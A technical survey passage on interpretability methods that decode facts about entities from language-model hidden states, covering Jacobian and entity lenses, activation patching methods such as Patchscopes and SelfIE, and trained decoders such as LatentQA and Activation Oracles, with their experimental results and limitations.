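The *attribute lens* applies the map for a relation to any hidden state and projects the result onto the vocabulary. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", about the former basketball player and US senator, the lens for "plays sport" yielded "basketball", and the lens for "attended university" yielded "Princeton".

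Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the attribute lens could recover facts that the model didn't output. They wrote 11,891 prompts that pushed GPT-J towards a false answer by repeating it. One prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then asked for the capital. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54% of the time. When the prompt told the model to repeat the false statement exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. This is good evidence that an attribute can be present in the hidden state when the model gives another answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lens's success came from the constant $b$, which favours common answers whatever the subject is.

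### The Jacobian lens

The relational map requires a researcher to choose a relation. The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, doesn't. It has one matrix per layer, which is the average effect of a hidden state on the model's final states over many unrelated texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] $$

The lens uses this matrix as $M$. Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average runs over prompts, positions $t$ and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but the lens outperformed the logit and tuned lenses with only 10 sequences. The method needs text but no labels or training, and it has no constant term.

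Averaging over later positions makes the lens better suited to subject states. "Basketball" can rank highly at "Jordan" even when the next word is "plays", as long as the state makes the model more likely to produce "basketball" later. Gurnee and colleagues describe the top tokens as the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce, averaged over contexts. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens ranked that step higher than the other two lenses did. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for tasks such as arithmetic and rhyme. Its readings in the first third of the network were mostly uninterpretable.

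Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested the Jacobian lens on city names. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers, prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For the 25 US cities where the model answered correctly, the median layer at which the state first entered the top five words at the city's token was 7 with the Jacobian lens and 22 with the logit lens. A wrong state never entered the top five with either lens. The phrase "the state containing" comes before the city in these prompts, so the results don't show that the Jacobian lens would find "Texas" from "Dallas" alone.

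An early reading is also ambiguous. The vector at "Dallas" might already encode Texas at layer 7, or it might encode only Dallas, with later layers adding Texas. $J_\ell$ could return "Texas" in both cases because it summarises what all the later layers do. The logit lens leaves out the later layers, so it doesn't have this ambiguity.

The evidence that Texas is encoded separately is better by the middle of the network. At layer 21, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the part of the vector along the lens's direction for "Texas" with the direction for "California". Across 40 such swaps between states, the model gave the new state's capital 92% of the time. Swapping the city's direction, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked only 65% of the time. The lens also ranked "Texas" highly at the last token of the prompt, but the same swap there gave the new capital in at most 8% of cases, so a word can be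 readable at a position where the model barely uses it.

Averaging has its own cost. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of many Jacobians doesn't have to resemble any one of them. They prove that for a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

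The quantity $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the output. The quantities $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later positions and across contexts, respectively. If a direction raised the score of "basketball" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowered it by 2 in the other half, its average effect on that score would be zero. The lens might therefore miss an attribute that the model retrieves only when a question requires it.

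This problem seems to affect names less than ordinary words. Zahedi and colleagues found that in Gemma the lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards. For the words in their antonym and translation tasks, the rank was still about 200 at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. They attribute the difference to averaging, because a word such as "flat" has different effects in different contexts.

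### The entity lens

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues used a variant of the Jacobian lens to ask why relational maps work for only some relations. Relations may differ in how linear they are, or the subject state may encode some attributes more prominently than others. If the second explanation is right, a readout built without information about the relation should predict which relations have faithful maps.

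Their *entity lens* computes Jacobians only at entities of one type, such as countries or people, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". With reference entities $s_i$ of the same type as the entity $e$, its two forms are

$$\text{plain: } \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i J_i s_e \qquad\qquad \text{contrastive: } \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i J_i (s_e - s_i)$$

The contrastive form is meant to remove what an entity shares with others of its type. For Russia, it should bring out "vodka" and "Kremlin" instead of "Europe". The only outside information the lens uses is the type of each entity, without a question, answers or subject-answer pairs. It drops the constant from the relational map, and it no longer needs $\beta$, because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

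The contrastive form depends heavily on the reference entities. For 61 people whose native language is French, the median rank of "French" was 47 when the eight references spoke other languages, and 665 when all eight spoke French, because subtracting them removed the answer. With the plain form, the ranks were 64 and 55. Rohweder and colleagues prefer the plain form because no set of references is neutral for every relation.

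They tested the 28 relations in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues that have named entities as subjects, using layer 17, roughly halfway through the network. For each relation, they recorded where the lens ranked the model's own answer and took the median over subjects. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank was about 7 for a country's capital, 17 for an athlete's sport, 5,000 for a person's father and 32,000 for a company's chief executive. They then compared the scores with the faithfulness of each relational map using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.74 for the contrastive form and 0.77 for the plain one.

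They checked several other explanations for the contrastive result. One was that a relation with few possible answers could be easy for any method. The average number of subjects per answer correlated weakly with faithfulness, at 0.36, but hardly at all with the lens score, and controlling for it raised the main correlation to 0.76. Another was that common words might be easier to predict. How readily the model produced each answer after generic text was nearly unrelated to both measures, and controlling for it also gave 0.76. With both controls, the correlation was 0.78. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of entity, including people, who are the subjects of 11 relations. The best measure based on word counts in OLMo's training data, the number of documents that mention the answer, reached 0.57.

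With only 28 relations, a few can change the correlation a lot. OLMo tokenizes a year with a bare space as the first token. The map and the model both predicted that space correctly, so the two relations about presidents' years appeared 100% faithful. Before Rohweder and colleagues fixed this, the correlation was only 0.42.

The relational maps' faithfulness scores may also be slightly too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation from 36 combinations using the same subjects on which they measured faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues had fixed $\beta$ once per model.

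### Seven models compared

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the analysis on six more models and included three readouts that need no Jacobian: the logit lens, a version of it that first subtracts the average state of the reference entities, and the attributes rate. Each number is a readout's correlation with the faithfulness of the relational maps.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Plain entity lens | Logit lens | Logit lens after subtraction | Attributes rate |
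|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.44 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The entity lenses are the most consistent across the seven models, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.77, and no model shows a clear difference between their two forms. The logit lens ranges from −0.20 to 0.79. It does better than both entity lenses on GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, and about as well on Mistral. Testing it on only one model could mislead, because it appears to be an excellent guide to which relations have faithful maps when tested on Qwen3 8B, but useless when tested on Pythia.

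The logit lens uses no Jacobian, yet its scores on Qwen3 8B follow faithfulness even more closely than the entity lens's do. This suggests that an entity lens and a relational map don't agree merely because both are averaged Jacobians.

The attributes rate is close to zero in four models and clearly negative in the other three. This is less surprising given that the rate doesn't depend on the relation. The capital and currency relations have mostly the same countries as subjects, so their rates must be similar, but in OLMo the map for capitals was 88% faithful and the map for currencies was 40% faithful. Pythia's figure is especially uninformative because the filters left no words to count for 2,663 subjects.

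The entity lens's consistency depends partly on the prompt. On Qwen3 8B, "{} is known for" at first gave a correlation of 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues noticed that the model produced unusually large vectors when the name came at the start of the input. Adding a line break before the name raised the correlation to 0.66, and they used the same fix on GPT-J, Pythia and the larger Qwen model. Of the other wordings they tried, "{} is" gave 0.24 and "Entity: {} is known for" gave 0.73. The reason for the line break is sound, but they looked for it after seeing a poor result.

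### Universities, rare names and famous namesakes

A correlation across relations is weak evidence about individual facts. Within a single relation, the entity lens's ranking of an answer correlated only weakly with the relational map's ranking. The median correlation was 0.24, and the correlation for a person's university was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to the data as well as the readouts.

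One problem is that they score only the first token of an answer, as Hernandez and colleagues do. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University", and OLMo's top token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that returned "University" for everyone would agree with the model 59% of the time, the same as the faithfulness they measured. That score makes the relation look fairly linear, even though the token "University" doesn't identify where a person studied.

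Another problem, which they call reference competition, is that the model may take a name to mean someone or something else. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. The lens may be reading the state correctly in these cases, since the last few tokens of the name seem to have led the model to the wrong entity. A trained probe would read the same state.

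A map's faithfulness also depends on the number of possible answers. When there are only a few, a map can be faithful even if the attribute isn't prominent. OLMo's map for the gender of a first name did much better than the entity lens predicted, though a name isn't really "known for" its gender. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse than predicted, since almost every subject has a different answer.

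The neutral prompt also favours an entity's best-known attributes. Rohweder and colleagues had OLMo write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct attribute appeared. Over 14 relations, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the attribute in its top five. A city's country appeared in 96% of the texts and in the lens's top five for 71% of cities. A person's father appeared in 11% of the texts and in the top five for 1% of people. The lens may therefore rank a fact low because it is obscure, even if the model knows it.

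### Where a fitted projection becomes a trained probe

The tuned lens is best understood as a probe trained to predict the model's next word, using the model's own predictions as labels instead of correct attributes. It can exploit any pattern in the state that helps to predict that word, whether or not the model uses the pattern.

The relational map is closer to a probe because it needs labeled examples, in this case eight subjects with their answers. Hernandez and colleagues argue that it isn't a probe, because they extract the matrix from the model instead of training it. A probe for birthplaces could learn from its labels that Italian surnames go with Rome even if the model didn't use surnames, whereas an averaged Jacobian can include that link only if the model's later layers use it.

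A baseline linear regression, fitted on eight examples to predict the final state from the subject state, was less faithful than the relational map. Each example gives the regression one pair of vectors but gives the relational map a full matrix of derivatives, so this result doesn't show that derivatives are better than training in general. A probe trained on hundreds of entities would be a fairer comparison.

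If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, then by Stein's lemma the averaged Jacobian would equal the matrix from a least-squares regression with unlimited data. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Jacobian lens along these lines. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few of their entries are much larger than the rest.

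A method that needs no training can also restrict the answer in advance. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) take the vector for a class name such as "France", subtract the average over all the class names, and use the result as a direction for recognising phrases about France. The researcher supplies the list of countries, so the answer has to be one of them, as with a trained probe.

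The "template lens" from Gurnee and colleagues is the clearest case of a lens turning into a probe. The Jacobian lens can be used to identify only single tokens, so they built the template lens to cover about 12,700 words, including long ones. For each word, they collected passages that lead up to it, averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages, and computed the direction that best separates those states from the states for other words. This is linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a classifier, with the words as labels.

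It is therefore reasonable to count a map as a reading of the model unless someone chose its parameters so that it returns the correct attributes. By this standard, the Jacobian lens and the entity lens are readings of the model. The relational map is too, except that researchers tune its layer and $\beta$ for agreement with the model's answers. Because the relational map is specific to one relation, it still needs the same kind of control as a probe, to show that its answers come from the subject and not from the map.

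Rohweder and colleagues ran such a control by separating relational maps into their parts. For 24 athletes, the complete map returned the correct sport 22 times, while the constant alone, which contains nothing about the athlete being tested, was right 6 times. Adding the plain entity lens's vector for the same athlete to the constant raised this to 21, but adding the vector for a different kind of entity lowered it to 3. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the complete map found 12 capitals, the constant alone found none, and the constant plus the country's entity-lens vector found 7.

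## Patching an entity's state into a second prompt

The projections covered so far score one token at a time, and a linear map can miss an attribute that the hidden state encodes nonlinearly. *Patching* avoids both limits. A researcher copies a subject's hidden state into a second run of a model, on a prompt such as "The sport played by x is", and the model completes the sentence. The answer can be several words long, and every layer after the insertion point can contribute to it. However, those layers also store facts, so a correct answer may include information that the copied state did not contain.

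### The procedure

Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out the general procedure in 2024 and named it Patchscopes. To read Michael Jordan's sport from his subject state, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a source text that contains the name, and save the hidden state at "Jordan" at a source layer, such as layer 10.
2. Run the decoding model on the inspection prompt "The sport played by x is" up to a target layer, such as layer 5.
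3. Overwrite the hidden state at the placeholder "x" with the saved state.
4. Run the remaining layers and let the model generate text.

The third step is

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the saved state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state that it replaces at position $i^*$ and layer $\ell^*$ of the second run. The function $f$ can transform the state on the way, but in most experiments it leaves the state unchanged. A configuration therefore consists of five choices: the inspection prompt, the position of the placeholder, the mapping $f$, the decoding model and the target layer.

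The logit lens is one such configuration. It leaves the state unchanged, uses the same model for both runs and inserts the state at the last layer. Since no layers remain, the model only normalises the state and applies the unembedding matrix, so the wording of the inspection prompt makes no difference. The tuned lens differs only in applying a trained mapping to the state. The wording matters when the state is inserted at an earlier layer, because the remaining layers combine the state with the words around it.

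In the prompt "The sport played by x is", the model predicts the answer at "is", one token after the placeholder "x". Attention has to carry information from "x" to "is", so the researcher must insert the state at a layer early enough for later layers to move it. Inserting it at the last layer would have no effect on the answer.

The source text can influence the second run only through the copied vector, so if the model answers "basketball" for Jordan and "golf" for Tiger Woods, with the same prompt and layers, the difference must come from their subject states. But as with the Jacobian lens, Jordan's state might only identify him, and later layers might add his sport. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching "can augment the representation with additional information". They therefore claim only that the model can extract the attribute from the state without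 its original context, not that the state encodes the attribute explicitly.

### Three kinds of inspection prompt

The simplest inspection prompt is a list of repeated items, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the patched state in place of the question mark. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used prompts of this kind to recover a model's next-word prediction from its intermediate layers. They tested four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on 2,000 passages. From layer 10 onwards, the method matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens did. In the first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens.

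A repetition prompt is less useful for reading attributes. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that readings from early layers mainly reflect the current token, while those from later layers increasingly reflect the next one. Reading a subject state this way is therefore likely to give the name or the next word rather than an attribute. The tuned lens has the same problem.

The second kind of prompt names a relation that the researcher has to choose, as in "The sport played by x is". Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested prompts such as "The largest city in x" on GPT-J. They took each subject's state from sentences in Wikipedia articles, generated 20 tokens and checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in that text. This method was more accurate than a logistic regression probe on six of twelve tasks.

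Naming the relation also makes some answers likely even without a patched state. A prompt about sport raises the probability of popular sports even if "x" is only a letter. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* deals with this bias by running the same prompt without patching and measuring how much each word's probability changes. Suppose the unpatched prompt gives "football" a probability of 0.30 and "basketball" 0.05, and patching in Jordan's state leaves "football" at 0.30 but raises "basketball" to 0.25. "Football" still ranks first, but only "basketball" has become more likely. This fits the paper's observation that the most faithful reading is often among the top ten candidates but not first.

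The third kind of prompt elicits an open description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt with three described entities, "Syria: Country in the Middle East", "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and a longer entry for Samsung, followed by "x". The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the patched state represents. The description can include attributes the researcher did not think to ask about. A missing attribute is only weak evidence that the state doesn't encode it, though, because a one-sentence description of Michael Jordan, for example, would probably leave out his university anyway.

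Asking a model what a vector means can give a different result from asking the model to repeat it. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) studied directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into components that often correspond to single concepts. One direction responded to words beginning with "Char". When they asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for the word's meaning, it gave descriptions that suited "charity" or "charming". Asking it to repeat the word four times worked better for recovering "Char" itself.

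### SelfIE and Future Lens

Two similar methods appeared within a few months of Patchscopes. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) put the hidden state in place of a user's message to a chatbot, mainly LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The message is one placeholder token repeated five times, and the state replaces all five at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. They begin the chatbot's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", and the model writes the rest.

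A model that has started a sentence tends to continue it with whatever usually follows. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the state may have held only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore give each generated word $t_i$ a relevancy score:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the inspection prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far and $h$ is the patched state. The score is how much the patched state changes the probability of the next word. "Everest" should score highly, while "attraction" should score close to zero because it is already likely after "popular tourist".

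A high relevancy score shows that the word depends on the patched state, but a low score doesn't show that the state lacks the information. Once the model has written "Michael Jordan, the American", the word "basketball" is likely with or without the patched state, so its relevancy would be low even if the state clearly encoded Jordan's sport. The score is therefore of limited use for deciding which facts about a named entity the state contains.

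Chen and colleagues also tested patching on facts the decoding model could not know in advance. They used TextWorld, which generates text-based games, to write passages in which objects change condition. They then patched in the hidden state from the last mention of an object and asked the model which of two conditions was true at the end of the passage. Across source layers, the answers were right about 60–80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This accuracy was similar to that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Because the games were newly generated, the answers had to come from the patched state. This is good evidence that patching can read information out of a state, but the test doesn't measure parametric knowledge, because the information came from the passage.

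Some failures were due to the decoding model. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 gave an answer other than the two options 27% of the time, compared with 18% for the 13-billion version and 4% for the 70-billion version. When Chen and colleagues excluded these responses, all three had similar accuracy.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether one hidden state contains information about words beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New", then "York". They copied the state at "in" into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" followed by an opening quotation mark. The copied state replaced the state at the quotation mark, at the same layer.

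Pal and colleagues tested 1,000 positions at which GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. At the best layer, the patched model reproduced that token 97% of the time but the one after it, the second token, only 20.8% of the time. A table of which token most often follows another got the second token right 20.1% of the time. When they replaced the ordinary prompt with ten trained vectors, accuracy on the second token rose to 48.4%. The hidden states were the same in both tests, so most of what the trained prompt recovered was already there when the ordinary prompts failed. They therefore warn that a failed reading doesn't mean the information is absent.

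For tokens three and four places ahead, *Future Lens* gives higher figures for the ordinary prompts, 30.0% and 36.5%. At each step, the patched model also received the correct earlier tokens, so by the fourth token it had three tokens of the true continuation. The higher figures therefore don't show that states hold more about distant tokens.

Pal and colleagues mostly read states at arbitrary words, but one of their examples, "Marty McFly from", includes a name. With their trained prompt, the middle-layer states at "Fly", the last token of the name, produced "movie". The layer 25 state at "from" produced "Back to the Future".

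These methods all leave the state unchanged, and in their basic form they use the same model for both runs. They differ in the other three choices.

| Method | Inspection prompt | Where the state goes | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | Last token | Last layer |
| Patchscopes, repetition | Repeated words | Last token | Same as source layer |
| Patchscopes, relation | "The largest city in x" | Last token | Every layer in turn |
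| Patchscopes, description | Three described entities | Last token | Same as source layer |
| SelfIE | Request to summarise a message | Five tokens inside the message | Layer 3 |
| Future Lens | Generic request or statement | Last token | Same as source layer |

### Describing popular and rare entities

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the description prompt to study how a model combines the tokens of a name. They selected the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset. They ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023, on each entity's name alone. They then took the last token's state at each of the first ten layers and patched it into the same layer of the description prompt.

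For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the patched state comes from the last token, which belongs to "Wales". With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", and with the state from layer 3, "Country in Europe". At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. At layer 6 it named Diana and gave the years of her birth and death, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. The state seems to incorporate the name from right to left, starting with the last token.

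The readings for other names changed in a similar way. Those for Dwayne Johnson began with the company Johnson & Johnson and reached the actor and wrestler at layer 3. Those for Will Smith began with the Smithsonian in Vicuna, but with the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia 12B. In Pythia, the readings for "Alexander the Great" began with Great Britain, moved to the Wall Street crash, and reached the Greek ruler only at layer 5.

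These sequences are good evidence about which parts of a name have reached its last token. They are weaker evidence about whether the hidden state contained the facts in the descriptions. Diana's humanitarian work could have been in the state at layer 6, or Vicuna could have added it after identifying her. Even the identification is open to doubt, because a model given only "Princess of Wales" might well guess Diana.

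To measure the trend across all 400 entities, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the generated descriptions with short ones from Wikipedia. Their main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the reference is "American former professional basketball player" and the model writes "American basketball player", all three of the model's words match, as do three of the five reference words, for a combined score of 0.75. "American baseball player" would still score 0.5, although the sport is wrong. A rising score shows that descriptions are getting closer to the reference, but not that a particular attribute is correct.

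The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Two other measures, including one that compares meanings instead of exact words, showed similar trends. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones, as one would expect if the model had learned less about them. The experiment can't show whether they scored lower because their states contain little information, or because the later layers have few facts to add even when the state identifies the entity well enough.

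Results from a larger decoding model are ambiguous in the same way. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B through a trained mapping, the descriptions generally improved for both groups. The larger model may be better at putting the states into words, but it may also store facts that the smaller one doesn't. Size didn't always help, since Pythia 6.9B scored higher than Pythia 12B.

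### Traces of the placeholder and the choice of layers

The decline after layer 5 may be due to the method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect what they call placeholder contamination. For Paris Hilton, Vicuna described the hotel company at layers 2 to 4 and the socialite at layers 5 and 6. At layer 7, it described the letter "x" instead, writing "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

This can happen because patching replaces the placeholder's state only from the target layer onwards. As the model generates a description, each new token attends to the "x" position at every layer. With a target layer of 7, that position holds the letter's state in the first six layers and Paris Hilton's only after that. In the description prompt, the first generated token is unaffected because the model predicts it at the patched position. In "The sport played by x is", even the first word of the answer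 can be affected, because "is" attends to "x" in the early layers.

The effect varies between names. The readings for Queen Victoria were still correct at layer 10, while those for Dwayne Johnson failed at layer 7. Because the source and target layers changed together, the average decline could also come from a change in the subject states. Keeping the target layer fixed would help separate these explanations.

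Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the source and target layers separately for prompts that name a relation. Accuracy was highest when both layers were in the early or middle part of GPT-J. They attribute the drop for late source layers to a shift towards predicting the next word, and the drop for late target layers to the placeholder. Chen and colleagues likewise found that inserting the state before layer 20 of LLaMA-2-70B's 80 layers usually worked better. They suggest that inserting it later leaves too few layers for the information to reach the end of the prompt.

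An early target layer therefore makes the readout more accurate but also gives the decoding model more layers in which to add facts. It also creates a mismatch when the source layer is late, because early layers don't normally receive such states. Barez and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch a key limitation of Patchscopes. An inserted state can push the model outside the range of states it encountered in training, causing some of the information to be distorted or lost. Researchers have since fine-tuned decoding models to handle inserted states.

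The scoring rule for named relations also hides how much the result depends on the layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an attribute as extracted if it appeared in the text from any target layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, so each state had 28 chances to produce the attribute. If a common answer such as "football" had a 3% chance of appearing by accident at each layer, and the layers were independent, it would appear at least once 57% of the time. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers give similar texts. However, a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 28 texts is correct.

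### The length of the inserted vector

The result also depends on the length of the inserted vector. Each layer normalises its input before computing an update, so the update at the patched position is about the same size however long the vector is. Suppose the state is (2, 1, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 0, 2), which gives (2, 1, 2). If the researcher first shrinks the state to a tenth of its length, the sum is (0.2, 0.1, 2), which is almost entirely the update, and the model can lose the state's content. If the researcher instead makes the state ten times longer, the sum is (20, 10, 2). The update hardly changes the state, so the model's layers can do little to process it.

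Kharlapenko and colleagues call the vector's length "a very sensitive hyperparameter". They generated explanations of each sparse-autoencoder direction at 32 lengths. Gemma 2B gave contradictory explanations at short lengths and generic phrases about a word used to refer to something specific at long ones. The best length varied between directions, but it often coincided with a dip in the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Researchers can use this dip to narrow down the lengths without knowing what the vector means. Uncertainty alone did not reliably identify the best length, because it was often lowest at lengths too short to give a correct explanation.

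A subject's hidden state already has a norm, so choosing the scale at which to patch it in is less arbitrary than for a direction from a sparse autoencoder. But the norms of hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, so a state from a late layer may be far too large for an early target layer.

Bad settings are hard to notice because the model still writes fluent text. Chen and colleagues used SelfIE to trace how LLaMA-2 answered a question about a fictitious person named McQueen. The readings went from Scotland to a doctor called McLean, and finally to McQueen as a psychiatry researcher. They interpret this as how the model arrived at its made-up answer. But the decoding model could have made up part of this sequence, and the readings alone aren't enough to tell.

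Plain patching also worked poorly on a newer model. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) tested SelfIE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. They took each vector from the end of the prompt "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the average over topics, so these were not subject states. They counted a generated description as a success if it was closer to the correct topic than to any other. With vectors scaled to one fixed length, untrained SelfIE succeeded for 0.04% of held-out topics. Trying six lengths per vector raised this to 1.3%, and raised the share of topics for which the correct one was among the 100 closest from 0.9% to 17.2%. With a trained mapping, the correct topic was the closest for more than 90% of topics, so the vectors contained information that plain patching failed to recover.

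## Training a mapping or a model to put a state into words

Plain patching inserts a vector where a model normally receives something else, such as the embedding of a word. Training can prepare the model, or a small mapping in front of it, to handle such vectors. In most designs, a training example consists of a hidden state $h$, a question $q$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Training then minimises the cross-entropy

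$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, h)\right]$$

This loss is low when the decoding model gives a high probability to each token of the target answer. The designs differ in which parameters $\theta$ they train and in where the target answers come from. The source of the answers matters for facts about entities because training can reward the decoding model for supplying a fact from its own weights. For example, the target answer "He played basketball" is true of Michael Jordan whether or not the vector at "Jordan" contains that fact.

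### Questions and answers about hidden states

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a copy of the model under study to answer questions about the original's hidden states. To get states with known content, they put an instruction before an ordinary request, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" A question about the resulting states might be "How will the assistant speak?", with the target answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview generated most of the training data. The 16,732 examples cover 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 passages of information for the model to use.

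A decoding model that receives the states of the instruction can answer by recovering the word "pirate" from them. In some examples, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the states of the request, which already contain information about the instruction because of attention. They took the states from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and inserted them at layer 0, in place of word embeddings, so that all the decoding model's layers could process them. Barez and colleagues present this fine-tuning as a remedy for the mismatch that distorts plain patching, but they question how far the learned mapping generalises.

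One test of generalisation used six relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, none of which appeared in the training questions. The decoding model received the states of a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and a question about the country's currency. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the first 15 layers.

| Relation | LatentQA | Plain patching | Linear probe |
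|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 86.9 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Food's country | 68.9 | 36.2 | 5.1 |
| Athlete's position | 65.2 | 51.0 | 75.9 |
| Athlete's sport | 90.4 | 28.9 | 53.8 |
| Product's company | 71.5 | 28.0 | 58.9 |
| Star's constellation | 39.2 | 24.6 | 17.5 |

Training clearly helped, because plain patching used the same model and did worse on every relation. The comparison with probes is much weaker, because Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who used GPT-J, an older model. A probe trained on Llama's states might do better.

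The table also doesn't show where the facts came from. The decoding model can answer "euro" from a state that only identifies Italy, because it can recall Italy's currency itself. Pan and colleagues credit its "language prior" for its success on new questions. They acknowledge that it may hallucinate, but argue that it couldn't do so well on these tests if it did. That is a good argument that the answers aren't invented, but it doesn't show whether a true fact was in the state or was recalled by the decoding model.

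The same ambiguity affects a test with hidden personas. Pan and colleagues told a model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, gave the decoding model only the hidden states from the user's messages, and asked it for the assistant's most famous discovery. GPT-4 matched the answer to a scientist. Accuracy rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 92% with the 8-billion version. The model playing the scientist and the decoding model both grew, so the improvement could reflect more informative states, better decoding or more factual knowledge.

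### Activation Oracles

A year after the first version of Pan and colleagues' work, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the same objective but expanded the training data to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. In this task, the oracle receives up to 20 consecutive states from a text and must write up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or after them.

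An oracle receives its vectors differently from the LatentQA decoding model. Instead of replacing a placeholder's state, Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to it after rescaling:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of the placeholder at layer 1 and $v_i$ is the vector to be read. If the placeholder's state has length 10 and the vector has length 200, the formula scales the vector down to length 10 before adding it. Plain patching was fragile because a suitable length had to be found for each vector, and the formula removes that need.

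The resulting oracles could answer kinds of questions that were not in their training data. They scored well above chance on seven new classification datasets, while untrained models scored close to chance. Karvonen and colleagues also ran four audits, which aim to discover what a model learned from fine-tuning. The oracles matched or beat earlier methods for reading hidden states on all four, and were the best method of any kind on three. The researchers also tested the oracles on planted facts about invented people, which are harder to guess from general knowledge.

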